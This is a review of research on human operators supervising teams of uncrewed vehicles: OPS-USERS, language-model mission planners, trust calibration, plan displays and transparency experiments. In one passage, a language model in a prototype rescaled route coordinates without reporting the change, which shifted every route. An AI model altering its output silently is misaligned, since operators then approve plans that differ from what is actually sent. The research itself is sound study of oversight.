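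For example, a fast plan might reach targets worth 90 points in 40 minutes but probably lose an aircraft, while a safer plan reaches targets worth 85 points in 45 minutes and brings every aircraft home. The fast plan is better on both stated criteria, points and time, but many commanders would choose the safer one.

Some loss on the stated criteria is almost unavoidable in such a comparison, because a planner that already finds the best plan for value and time can only do as well or worse on them once risk is also given weight. The finding therefore doesn't establish that people are bad at setting weights.

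The interviews favour the second reading, but people can invent good reasons for their choices afterwards. Whether a safer plan counts as an error depends on who has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. A commander may have accepted the risk because troops on the ground need help within 40 minutes. A better experiment would use more than six people, state the acceptable risk in the instructions, and test whether operators still departed from it.

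In *Trust-Based Design of Human-Guided Algorithms*, Thomer (2007) had people plan routes for military aircraft with a tool designed to help them judge when to trust its solutions. The design affected trust and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans. Thomer concluded that operators still needed more information about how the tool reached a solution.

Letting operators set the weights may also save them effort without improving the plan. In a study by Bruni and Cummings that Clare describes, people matched missiles to targets. Those who could choose and rank the planner's criteria did no better than those who planned more manually, but they needed significantly fewer steps. OPS-USERS operators are often under pressure to decide within seconds, but the people in this study were not.

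### From a sentence to a plan

On/off controls cover only the goals that designers included. Several planners from 2025 and 2026 instead use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so an operator can state a goal in ordinary words.

A demonstration in *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) comes closest to letting the operator change the weights. The operator might write that one robot is carrying important cargo. A language model then chooses an objective, such as finishing the whole job quickly or protecting the robot that would otherwise fare worst, and gives each robot a priority weight. The model can't change anything else, and conventional software does the numerical planning.

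This keeps the model's output short enough for a person to check. But an operator can't tell from Robot 1's weight of 0.8 which robot will have to wait, so they also need to see the plan.

Other systems turn the operator's words into tasks without changing the formula the planner optimises. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that turns one sentence, such as a request to check houses for fire, into routes for up to five aircraft. A model marks places to inspect on an old aerial map, and fixed software divides them among the aircraft so that the last one returns as early as possible. An operator who wants a particular house checked first can't express that through the route formula.

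The system displays the chosen places on the map before the aircraft leave. In simulations, the aircraft located the incident in 244 of 255 missions. Five of the 11 failures occurred because the model had not marked any place near the incident, which an alert operator might have noticed on the map. In the other six, an aircraft flew over the incident but the image-checking software did not report it, so checking the plan would not have helped.

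An earlier prototype let the language model write the routing code. One model rescaled the coordinates without reporting it, which shifted every route. If that happened after the operator had checked the map, the aircraft would have flown to places the operator had not approved. The researchers replaced the generated code with fixed software. Any such system should display the exact routes it will send to the vehicles.

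Automatic checks can catch some errors before a person looks. *CommandSwarm* (2026) describes software that uses a model to turn speech or text into a behaviour tree, a structured set of actions and conditions for robots to follow. The software screens the command for safety, limits the model to permitted actions and checks that the tree is valid before running it in a simulator. These checks suit malformed or forbidden commands, but they would probably miss a valid tree that does the wrong task, such as searching the north when the operator asked for the south.

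A language model may also produce a different plan the next time it receives the same instruction, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out. An operator who approved one plan therefore has little assurance about the next, and needs to check each one. In OPS-USERS, by contrast, selecting area coverage always sets the same weights.

### What the user studies measured

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant user study. The system turns spoken or drawn instructions into a plan for three aircraft, in which one maps obstacles, one searches for survivors and one relays radio signals. Before approving the plan, the operator sees a short summary and can read the language model's reasoning and the code. If the operator rejects the plan, the model replans with the operator's correction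 as a high-priority constraint.

Ten operators tried four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for 400 trials in all. A version in which the model had no specialist knowledge or worked examples succeeded in 11% of trials and is not shown in the table.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average time | Workload score, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the code | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
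| Model plans, no review | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Model plans, operator reviews | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

Review raised the success rate by 32 percentage points and added an average of 76 seconds. That is little time to read code, so operators probably relied mainly on the summary. Half of the failures without review involved wind zones that appeared more than a minute into the trial. An operator who received a weather alert had newer information than was used for the original plan, so the improvement didn't come only from spotting the model's mistakes.

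The workload result is unclear, because the results table shows lower workload with review, but in the text review raises the score from 28.3 to 42.8. The comparison with manual work also favours the system, since the manual alternative was to write and debug a program. OPS-USERS, where an operator creates a search task with a right-click, would be a harder baseline to beat. On the other hand, the study used Qwen-14B-Chat, a small model from 2023, and current models should make fewer planning errors.

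Ji and colleagues found that the system produced a successful new plan in 97% of the cases that operators flagged, but they do not report how many bad plans operators approved or how many good ones operators rejected. Operators may have missed bad plans in some of the 6% of missions that failed despite review, but those missions could also have failed for other reasons.

The other user studies provide less evidence on this point. In a small pilot for *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), people directed robots that take apart electric-car batteries. Each of the 14 instructions ran only after a participant had approved an ordered list of tasks. Participants reported low workload, but the pilot did not compare the interface with any other. Getting from instruction to action took 198 seconds on average, which would take up most of a five-minute period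 between rule changes in OPS-USERS.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chat with UAV*, report that their system made interaction smoother and task execution more flexible in a user study. Neither finding shows how well people catch errors in a plan. Sautenkov and colleagues had no human participants and plan to measure workload and error detection next.

Researchers could test error detection directly by planting known mistakes in some plans, such as a shifted route or a missing building, and counting how many operators approve them. Layton and colleagues used a similar method in their thunderstorm case for airline pilots. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a bad route, so it would be worth testing whether operators catch more planted errors with or without the explanation.

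## What operators add to the automation, and when they subtract

An operator can add little to a planner that performs well alone. To measure what people contributed, Cummings and colleagues compared operators who worked with the OPS-USERS planner against an "obedient operator" who did whatever the planner proposed.

The obedient operator was one person who ran 27 ten-minute missions, nine at each prompt interval (30, 45 and 120 seconds). This person opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted the plan, generally responded within half a second, and never created a search task. The operator still had to identify targets and approve weapon launches.

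The operators in this comparison were the nine consenters from the fixed-interval experiment, whom Cummings and colleagues call collaborators here. They used what-if assignments to change about 30% of the planner's proposals, mostly in small ways, and could create search tasks at any time. They were busy for 44% of the mission on average, so they had time to spare.

| Measure | Collaborators compared with the obedient operator |
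|---|---|
| Area covered | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time targets tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

### Which tasks gained from human guidance

Both gains were in searching. A vehicle looks only four waypoints ahead, while an operator can see the whole map and notice neglected areas. Operators can also judge when to search an area again, which can turn up a target but doesn't add to area coverage. That may be why the gain in targets found was larger than the gain in area coverage and held at every interval.

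Operators had little room to improve tracking. The automation tracked found targets 79% to 99% of the time, and operators could help only indirectly, by looking for lost ones. Cummings and colleagues caution that this result is specific to the numbers of vehicles and targets in a short scenario. A team with twice as many targets might lose more of them and give the operator more to do.

Destroying a hostile target follows a fixed routine once a person has labelled it, so it makes sense that guidance did not speed this up. But it is odd that collaborators found so many more targets and destroyed no more hostile ones. The extra targets may have been friendly, turned up too late in a ten-minute mission, or had to wait for the team's only armed aircraft. Cummings and colleagues use targets found as a proxy for search quality, since the eventual aim was to destroy as many hostile targets as possible.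 The 50% gain is only in finding targets, so it doesn't show that the mission went 50% better.

They still class destroying targets as a joint task for people and automation, because a person must make the decision to fire. That is a sound reason, but it is based on responsibility rather than the performance figures.

### Why the area advantage faded at 120 seconds

As the gap between prompts grew, the obedient operator's vehicles covered steadily more ground, while the collaborators' coverage levelled off once the gap passed 45 seconds. Cummings and colleagues think coverage grew because the vehicles could search for longer while new tracking tasks waited for approval.

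A rough calculation suggests that the effect could be large enough. A task that arises at a random moment waits 15 seconds on average if approvals come every 30 seconds, and 60 seconds if they come every 120. If a mission produces six such tasks, the longer interval frees 270 seconds of vehicle time. Four vehicles have a combined 2,400 seconds in a ten-minute mission. If they normally spend half of that searching, their search time rises by more than a fifth. Coverage would rise by less, because the vehicles would spend some of the extra time over areas already searched.

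The gap may also have closed because the collaborators had fewer chances to contribute. Changing 30% of the proposals means six changed plans in a mission with about 20 prompts, but only one or two in a mission with five. Any search task they created would also have waited longer for approval.

The spare-time explanation is an inference. If it is right, longer intervals should also delay tracking and attacks. The number of hostile targets destroyed did not vary significantly with the interval, but that count would not show whether an attack came a minute late. Records of how long each vehicle spent searching would be a much better test.

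The collaborators' advantage also may not have faded at all. Their lead was statistically significant at 30 and 45 seconds and not at 120, but a lead can lose significance without shrinking much. A direct test of whether the lead changed with the interval found no significant effect (p = 0.50).

If the fading is real, the 30% figure is less impressive, because the largest gains in coverage came at the intervals where the automation performed worst. Cummings and colleagues could not tell whether the automation had reached its best at 120 seconds, and it might have covered more ground with approvals every three or four minutes. A designer deciding whether to employ an operator should compare the automation with and without one, each at its best setting. On these figures, the operator would then add little or nothing to coverage but would still find over 20% more targets.

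### What nine collaborators say about a typical operator

Cummings and colleagues left the 22 participants who were not consenters out of the comparison because the consenters had performed best in the fixed-interval experiment. Selecting participants this way can create an apparent advantage even if the typical operator has none.

Suppose the 31 participants matched the automation on average, and their scores had a standard deviation of 15%. The nine highest scorers would then beat the automation by about 17%. The real distortion is probably smaller, because the consenters qualified by following the prompts and weren't necessarily the highest scorers. Still, nobody can tell from their results what the average participant added. Comparing all 31 with the obedient operator would have measured this directly.

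One person ran every obedient mission, but this seems a lesser problem. An operator who accepts every plan makes few decisions, so a second obedient operator would probably have got similar results. The operator still had to identify targets and approve launches, and 27 missions of practice might have helped with those tasks.

The comparison is good evidence that some people can improve the search when they use the system as intended, but it is not a reliable way to predict what a newly trained operator will do.

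### Strong and weak performers in 60 later missions

Clare got closer to typical operator performance by reanalysing all 60 of the 20-minute missions from the experiment on changing objectives. Those missions covered an average of 61.7% of the area, about a tenth more area than the 56.2% covered by an obedient mission that Clare ran under the same conditions.

Individual missions varied widely around that average. Clare used a clustering algorithm to sort them by final coverage into a strong group of 11, a middle group of 23 and a weak group of 26. The strong group averaged 76.6% coverage. The search speed Clare fitted to the weak group implies a final coverage of about 50%, which is lower than the obedient mission's.

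The table compares how the strong and weak groups worked. It combines the rates and durations that Clare used to represent each group in a simulation, so the replanning rates and the totals are approximate.

| Per two minutes | Weak group | Strong group |
|---|---|---|
| Search tasks created | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Replans | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Time spent on each replan | 7.7 s | 4.5 s |
| Total time replanning and creating search tasks | 29 s | 30 s |

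Strong performers did much more in almost the same time. They reviewed each plan faster and used the time saved for extra search tasks, which took under three seconds each. This fits Clare's finding that utilization did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups also did not differ significantly in their use of what-if assignments or in how often they changed the objective function.

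The strong group was also less satisfied with the planner's plans. Across all 60 missions, operators who gave lower satisfaction ratings tended to create more search tasks (a correlation of −0.39). Clare treats satisfaction as a rough substitute for trust and suggests that strong performers recognised the planner's weaknesses and made up for them. But operators gave these ratings after the mission. Someone who requests 44 searches in 20 minutes will see the planner reject more of them than someone who requests 24, and might like it less as a result.

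### How an operator can do worse than the automation

In the table, the obedient operator created no search tasks and still covered more ground than the weak performers, who created two dozen per mission. Search tasks therefore do not always help, and creating too few of them does not explain the weak performers' results.

If the deficit is real, something about the tasks or their timing must have reduced the weak group's coverage. An operator might send a vehicle across the map to an area that another vehicle has just searched, or ask for a close look at one bay while half the map remains unvisited. Slow reviews could reduce coverage further, since a search that made sense when the operator asked for it may be redundant by the time the vehicles receive it. Testing these guesses would require a record of how much new ground each search task covered, compared with what the vehicle would have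 covered otherwise.

Some of the deficit comes from how Clare formed the groups. If missions vary at all by chance, the lowest 26 will average less than the whole set even if every operator is equally good. The obedient figure also comes from a single mission, and another run might have been a few points higher or lower.

A later experiment by Clare gives a fairer idea of how often operators reduce coverage, because it counts every participant. Of 96 missions run by 48 people, 80 covered more than the 56.2% reached in the mission where the operator agreed to everything, and 16, or about one in six, covered less. The average was 63.0% and the best was 85.0%. The comparison still relies on that single mission as its baseline.

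Despite the huge gap in area covered, the strong and weak groups did not differ significantly in how many targets they found. When Clare regrouped the missions by targets found, the best and worst groups did not differ significantly in how often they replanned, how long they spent replanning or how many search tasks they created. The strong group's habits are therefore linked to covering more area, and these missions give no good reason to train operators to copy them if the main goal is finding targets.

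This is hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison, in which operators helped more with finding targets than with coverage. The length of the mission may be the reason. Most teams found most of the ten targets in 20 minutes anyway, so a good operator could make less difference than in a ten-minute mission.

### When frequent replanning helps

Strong performers replanned four times every two minutes, or once every 30 seconds. That is about as often as the system prompted people in the worst condition of the fixed-interval experiment, where frequent prompts raised workload and reduced performance, so frequency alone can't explain both results.

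One known difference between the experiments is that a clock set the pace of prompts in the fixed-interval experiment but not in the later one. Replanning at a convenient moment should interrupt operators less than replanning on cue, but choosing the pace is evidently not enough to protect performance. The operators whose rapid replans reduced performance in the fixed-interval experiment, according to Cummings and colleagues, had also chosen their pace. Even with the dial that Clare and colleagues provided, missions that started at 30 seconds went worse.

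Review time probably matters as well. At the strong group's rate of replanning, its 4.5-second reviews take up 15% of the operator's time, while the weak group's 7.7-second reviews would take up 26%. Clare measured this difference in review time within the later experiment, and it was statistically significant. Slow reviews may also explain the trouble in the fixed-interval experiment, but this is conjecture.

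Replanning may help when the operator also adds a new task. Strong performers created slightly more than one search task per replan, and weak performers slightly fewer than one. When an operator replans without adding a task, the planner only rearranges the tasks it already has. If those are mostly tracking tasks, approving them sooner takes vehicles away from searching, whereas approving a search of an empty corner assigns vehicles to searching.

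The obedient operator's results offer some support for this idea. This operator added no search tasks and spent almost no time on reviews, yet coverage was still lowest when approvals were most frequent. Overload can't explain that, which suggests that some of the harm from frequent replanning comes from what the vehicles are told to do. The support is limited because the overall effect of the interval on area coverage was not statistically significant. It is also conjecture that the operators who imposed rapid replans in the fixed-interval experiment added little information. They may have created many search tasks in the wrong places.

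An experiment could separate these explanations by holding the number of replans constant. Half the operators would replan on a fixed schedule and the other half when they chose, and only some in each half could create search tasks. If a replan is worthwhile because of the new information it includes, operators who can't add any should cover less ground the more often they replan, however quickly they review the plans.

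## Displays of plan quality and their effect on trust

The strong performers in Clare's 60 missions spent about 4.5 seconds on each replan. Nobody can read through a schedule for four vehicles in that time, so an OPS-USERS operator has to judge a plan largely from two graphics, a graph of the plan score on the map display and a set of coloured shapes on the comparison screen.

The graph is in the lower left corner of the map. According to Clare and colleagues, it shows the current plan's score in blue and the score the planner predicts for its proposal in red. When red is above blue, the planner scores its proposal higher than the current plan.

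The comparison screen shows each plan as a shape. The current plan is grey and on the left, the working plan is blue and in the middle, and the planner's proposal is green and on the right. The upper half of each shape is a grid showing how much of the map the vehicles would search. The lower half is a ladder with three levels that fill to show the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the plan assigns.

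A configural display combines several quantities into one figure. People can compare two figures by eye faster than they can remember and weigh eight numbers. In their configural display, Cummings and colleagues intended the shape with the most colour to represent the best plan.

### What the shapes leave out

The most colourful plan on a display is not always the best. Suppose the operator has edited the planner's proposal, and both versions would search the same area.

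| Tasks assigned | Planner's proposal | Operator's working plan |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Medium priority | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Low priority | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Average fill | 83% | 72% |

If the three levels take up equal space, the proposal has more colour even though it leaves out one of the two high-priority tasks. An operator who looks at the top level first would notice the omission, but one who follows the general rule that more colour means a better plan would choose the wrong plan.

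The ladders also leave out timing, so a plan that reaches a target in one minute fills the same level by the same amount as one that takes ten. The grid shows how much area is searched but not the chance of finding anything there, so empty water counts as much as the bay where a boat has just disappeared.

The shapes also don't show how likely a plan is to work. The map shows uncertainty about targets as greyed-out regions, but the planner doesn't show uncertainty about the vehicles, so a plan that depends on an aircraft with a failing engine looks as reliable as one that doesn't.

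### Why a high score proves little

The planner uses the same formula to choose a plan and to score it, so a high score means only that the plan is good according to that formula. In the earlier ferry example, the graph would have shown the better plan 30 points below the worse one.

Cummings and colleagues describe the graph as a comparison of expected and actual performance, and an operator could easily take "performance" to mean results. Clare and colleagues describe both values as plan scores. Neither shows how many targets the team has found or whether earlier forecasts came true.

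A graph of past forecasts against outcomes would be more informative. If the planner had predicted that each of its last five plans would search another 12% of the map, and each had searched only 7%, the operator would have reason to discount the next forecast. But the graph would show errors only in the quantities that the planner forecasts, so it would not reveal a missing goal.

### Trust and good judgement are different things

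Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the automation performs. An operator who overtrusts the planner relies on it more than its performance justifies, and one who undertrusts it relies on it too little. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) call accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse".

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire. They can also count how often people accept the automation's plans, but neither measure shows whether people accept the right plans. In the experiment by Forest and colleagues, for example, participants trusted solutions more when they came from an interface that did not produce the best plans by the stated criteria.

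A display can raise trust without improving judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a planner makes 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad. A designer then replaces a plain list of tasks with a polished graphic that makes every proposal look more convincing.

| Measure | Plain list | Polished graphic |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted, out of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
| Bad plans accepted, out of 20 | 8 (40%) | 13 (65%) |
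| All plans accepted, out of 100 | 68 | 85 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 79 |
| Trust rating, 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The graphic looks like an improvement because trust is higher and the operator makes more correct decisions. The acceptance rate has also moved closer to the planner's success rate of 80%, which a researcher might take as better calibration.

But the operator has become no better at distinguishing good plans from bad ones. Psychologists measure that ability with a quantity called sensitivity:

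sensitivity = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of bad plans accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is 0.67 − (−0.25), or about 0.93, with the plain list and 1.28 − 0.39, or about 0.90, with the graphic. The graphic hardly changes the operator's ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, but the operator accepts more of them. This increases the number of correct decisions because most of the proposals are good. An operator who accepted all 100 without looking would make even more correct decisions, 80 in total.

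The graphic prevents 12 wrong rejections and causes 5 wrong acceptances, so it harms the mission overall if accepting a bad plan does more than 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. In OPS-USERS, an operator who rejects a good plan leaves the vehicles working on the last approved plan, which may do very little harm, but accepting a bad plan could mean losing track of a hostile target.

The OPS-USERS experiments can't show whether the system's displays help or hurt operators' judgment of its proposals. The researchers recorded operators' ratings and how often they changed the proposals, but had no independent measure of each proposal's quality. The evidence on displays comes from other simulations.

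### A forecast of trouble that made trouble

Before OPS-USERS, MIT researchers tested displays that warned an operator of future scheduling problems. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Each target had a short window for attack, which participants could ask to postpone. Requests made 15 minutes ahead almost always succeeded, while those made at the last moment always failed.

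Three people used each of four displays:

| Display | What the operator got |
|---|---|
| Manual | A table of target times and the next expected actions |
| Passive | A colour-coded timeline for each aircraft |
| Active | The timeline, with predicted busy periods highlighted and a suggestion of which target to postpone |
| Super-active | The timeline, with the computer arming and firing automatically unless the operator vetoed it |

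Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events, such as new threats or targets, and the other with 13.

The group with the active display scored lowest with 13 events, although the researchers had expected the display to help most when the operator was busy. With 7 events, the four groups performed about equally well.

Three accounts of the experiment differ on how firm this result is. Cummings and Mitchell write that the active group did significantly worse than all the others. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee) reports a significant difference between the active and passive groups (p = 0.027). The full report, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), found a significant difference only between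 the active and super-active groups (p = 0.032), and the overall difference between displays was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.076). Each group had three people, so one weak participant could account for much of any of these differences.

The participants' behaviour plausibly explains the poor scores. In the busy session, the active group asked to postpone targets an average of 27 times, and no other group averaged more than 16. The active group was trying to clear every predicted conflict from the next 15 minutes of the schedule while the aircraft needed immediate attention.

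Cummings and Mitchell blame how the display presented its forecasts. It highlighted predicted conflicts by dimming everything else on the timeline, and distant conflicts stood out as strongly as near ones. Conflicts predicted for the next five minutes were highly likely to happen, while those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely. Participants knew this, but under pressure they treated all of them as equally likely.

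Highlighting all predicted conflicts identically doesn't show operators which ones are more likely or more urgent. Suppose a conflict three minutes away has a 90% chance of happening and one thirteen minutes away has a 30% chance. If both would do the same damage and each takes a minute to fix, fixing the near one prevents three times as much expected damage. There will probably also be time to fix the distant one later, if it still exists.

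The display also did not show the consequences of its suggestions. Postponing one target could make the aircraft late for the next, so clearing one conflict often created another. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee add that participants had no good rule for when to stop. Many kept asking for a particular delay until they got it.

Mitchell and colleagues also recorded how long the aircraft were left waiting. In the busy session, 72% of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed that an aircraft needed something. This kind of waiting had a correlation of −0.89 with the performance score. The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because a missed target both added to the waiting time and lowered the score. Still, it is consistent with operators looking at the wrong part of the schedule.

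Cummings and Mitchell suggest that operators using the super-active display, which let the computer fire automatically, became complacent and failed to stop attacks on targets that headquarters had removed from the list. The evidence for this is weak. Participants destroyed only seven wrong targets in all the busy sessions, the differences between displays weren't significant, and according to Mitchell and colleagues, the group that did everything by hand made the most such mistakes.

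### Showing the consequences in one place

Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee then tested a redesign with 15 participants. They replaced the strong highlighting with a dashed outline and, for two of the three groups, added a figure beside each aircraft's timeline. A triangle grew out of the figure for each predicted problem, with late arrivals on the left and conflicts on the right. If the operator ticked a target, yellow triangles showed what postponing it would do. Like the shapes in OPS-USERS, the figure was a configural display with a what-if function.

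In the local version, ticking a target changed only the figure for that aircraft. In the "quasi-global" version, it changed the figures for all four. A third group had only the timeline.

The local version produced significantly better scores than the other two at both workload levels (p = 0.004). The quasi-global version was no better than the plain timeline, although it contained more information. People who used the quasi-global version ticked and unticked the same target an average of 18.2 times, compared with 8.7, apparently to work out what had changed.

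The result is surprising because a conflict involves at least two aircraft, and the local version left out the effect on the others. The researchers' explanation is that the local version gave people just enough information to make an adequate decision quickly. They warn that such shortcuts can fail in situations that don't suit them.

The best performers also concentrated on the problems that mattered most. Operators with higher scores tended to request fewer delays (a correlation of −0.55) and fix more late arrivals (0.55). A late arrival guaranteed a missed target, while a conflict only meant a busy period in which the operator might miss one. The researchers suggest dropping conflicts from the figure.

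The shapes in OPS-USERS summarize the whole team, as the quasi-global version does, but an OPS-USERS operator compares three finished plans and doesn't have to combine four separate figures. The earlier results are probably better evidence for showing the effects of a choice in one place than against team-wide displays. If so, the weakness in OPS-USERS is that the operator has to work out from the ladders which task an edit has pushed out. A line of text naming the task would be easier to use.

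### Showing reasons and doubts

The MIT displays showed what might go wrong but gave little insight into how the software had reached its advice. Later experiments tested displays that explained the software's reasoning, which researchers call transparency. Many of them use a framework with three levels: the automation's goal, the reason for recommending a particular action, and the predicted result.

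In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) varied how much a software agent revealed to a person directing a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and measured performance, trust and workload. The work belonged to IMPACT, a US military project on managing such teams. In another IMPACT experiment, which Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) describe in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, people defended a base while an agent managed the vehicles.

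Overall, the IMPACT results favour transparency. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016), an overview of this work and a related project with ground robots, reports that as the agents revealed more, people performed better and calibrated their trust better. In IMPACT, according to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems, this calibration meant that people accepted the agent's plan when it was correct and rejected it when it was not. The polished graphic in the invented example did not bring this improvement. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) adds that the benefits need not come with a higher workload.

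Displaying uncertainty had more mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues report that people seemed to find displays that included uncertainty less usable, but they performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), they warn that displaying uncertainty could reduce trust as well as usability. Chen and colleagues found that adding uncertainty did not raise trust any further.

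These findings are a problem only if the aim is to maximize trust. A display that shows that a plan depends on a doubtful assumption should lower an operator's trust in that plan. Thinking about the doubt is also extra work, which may be why people liked the display less. A designer who chose the display with the best ratings could therefore reject the one that led to better decisions.

OPS-USERS would need more than a new graphic to show this kind of information, because its planner doesn't calculate uncertainty. A rough substitute would be to run the planner ten times with slightly different fuel levels and travel times, and report how often each high-priority task still fits. Each run takes less than a second. "The attack fits in 6 of 10 cases" would give an operator more information than a solid block of colour, though it would cover only the kinds of variation the designers included.

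### Advice that people can check

Researchers need to know which advice is right to measure correct acceptance and correct rejection. A group centred on the University of Western Australia has run a series of experiments in which the researchers know this.

In Tatasciore and colleagues' version, a person chooses between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 150 missions. The vehicles differ in how long they take, how easily others could detect them and how much fuel they use, and each mission weights these factors differently. Rain, traffic and other conditions on the route can change the figures. A program called the Recommender suggests a vehicle and is right 80% of the time. The low-transparency display shows how heavily the program weighted each factor, and the high-transparency display adds bar graphs of how it calculated each vehicle's figures.

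For example, suppose speed is nearly all that matters. Vehicle 1 would need 17 minutes, including 5 for rain on its route, and vehicle 2 would need 14. If the program doesn't account for the rain, it recommends vehicle 1, and the graph shows a bar of 12 minutes with no rain symbol above it. The map shows the rain, so a person who compares it with the graph can see the mistake and choose vehicle 2.

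The screen does not flag the error. The graph shows the calculation, and the map gives the operator independent information to check it against. The score graph in OPS-USERS shows only the result, without the calculation or any independent information to check it against.

Results from this task have generally favored transparency. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), people took an average of 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision with high transparency and 18.0 with medium transparency, and rated their workload at 53.0 and 57.6 respectively. The display made no difference to their trust, but trust averaged 3.14 with a more reliable program and 2.30 with a less reliable one. People's overall trust therefore followed the program's reliability, though they could still have been poor at spotting its individual mistakes.

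In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), high transparency raised the share of correct advice that people accepted and improved their sensitivity. They also made correct decisions faster, with less workload and more trust.

The same experiment tested labels that gave the program's confidence in its advice. The labels made no difference overall, but when they showed lower confidence, people rejected more of the bad advice and accepted less of the good advice. They also took longer and reported more workload. Lower-confidence labels made people more cautious in general, the opposite of the polished graphic's effect. This caution is useful only if the program's confidence tends to be lower when its advice is wrong.

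### The results from 2025

Two papers from 2025 complicate the case for transparency. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations separately from that of recommendations. In the study, 142 students chose vehicles while seeing no extra information, a medium amount or a lot. Each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without.

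Recommendations made people faster and more accurate, but worse at judging whether the information on the screen was correct. This suggests that they examined that information less closely once they had an answer. The airline pilots who accepted a route between two thunderstorms did something similar.

Extra information sped up decisions, reduced workload and raised trust, but it significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation. Extra information can therefore raise people's trust in a system without improving their choices. People chose better with a recommendation than without one, so the results don't support hiding it.

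In two further experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let people decide whether to see the detailed graphs. This could make them more attentive, because people presumably ask for information they intend to use. They asked for the graphs on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than when the researchers chose the display.

People also did not ask for the graphs more often on missions labelled high-risk, where mistakes took more off their bonuses. Losing part of a bonus is a weak stand-in for losing an aircraft, but the result suggests that operators can't be relied on to request an explanation when it matters most.

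More surprisingly, high transparency did not improve accuracy even when everyone had to see the graphs, though it made decisions faster. The first of the two experiments had 73 participants, which the researchers had calculated would give a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as in their earlier work. Either they missed the effect by chance, or the true effect is smaller than they had estimated from the earlier studies. When they pooled all their experiments with this task, high transparency improved accuracy, raised trust, and reduced decision time and workload. The pooled result is the best current estimate for this task, and the new experiments are a reason to expect a modest benefit.

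There is less reason to expect a display to help people catch more bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several studies in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the automation, and they rejected no more of its wrong advice than before, and sometimes less. More agreement can still raise overall accuracy, as the invented example shows, because most of the advice is right. If a planner's rare mistakes are serious, a designer should look at correct rejections separately from overall accuracy.

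### How much of this an OPS-USERS operator could use

The Australian task is much simpler than supervising a team of vehicles. It has two options, one of which is right, and the mission pauses until the participant chooses. An OPS-USERS operator compares plans for four vehicles while messages arrive and targets move, and often nobody knows which plan is best. Tatasciore and colleagues note that transparency does not appear to make up for time pressure or competing tasks, both of which are normal in OPS-USERS.

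People using a high-transparency display needed 13.5 seconds to choose correctly between two vehicles. If an OPS-USERS operator spent that long on every plan, with a replan every 30 seconds, they would spend 45% of the mission reviewing plans, three times the share that strong performers spent.

Explaining every proposal in full would therefore take too much of operators' time, and operators may not ask for an explanation when they should. The screen could open with a detailed comparison when a proposal drops a high-priority task or takes a vehicle off a hostile target, and with the shapes alone when little has changed. The choice should depend on how the tasks change rather than on the plan score, because a plan can score very well even when the scoring formula contains a serious mistake.

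## A simulation model of trust, intervention and workload

Designers of a system like OPS-USERS normally have to recruit new participants to test whether a display or a prompt threshold works. Clare built the Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling (CHAS) model, a simulation that could replace some of this testing. Its equations represent one operator and the automation over a whole mission. A designer can enter a shorter review time, for example, and see how area coverage, trust, replanning and utilization change in the simulation.

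The model tracks totals, such as how many map cells remain unsearched, and rates, such as how many search tasks the operator creates every two minutes. It does not represent individual vehicles, targets or plans.

### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

CHAS uses system dynamics, a method for simulating systems whose parts keep affecting one another. The method represents a system as stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity that builds up or drains away, like the water in a bath, and a flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. The simulation advances in small time steps and updates each stock from its flows.

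Delays matter because people act on old information. For example, someone in a cold shower turns up the heat, feels no change for a few seconds, turns it up again and gets scalded.

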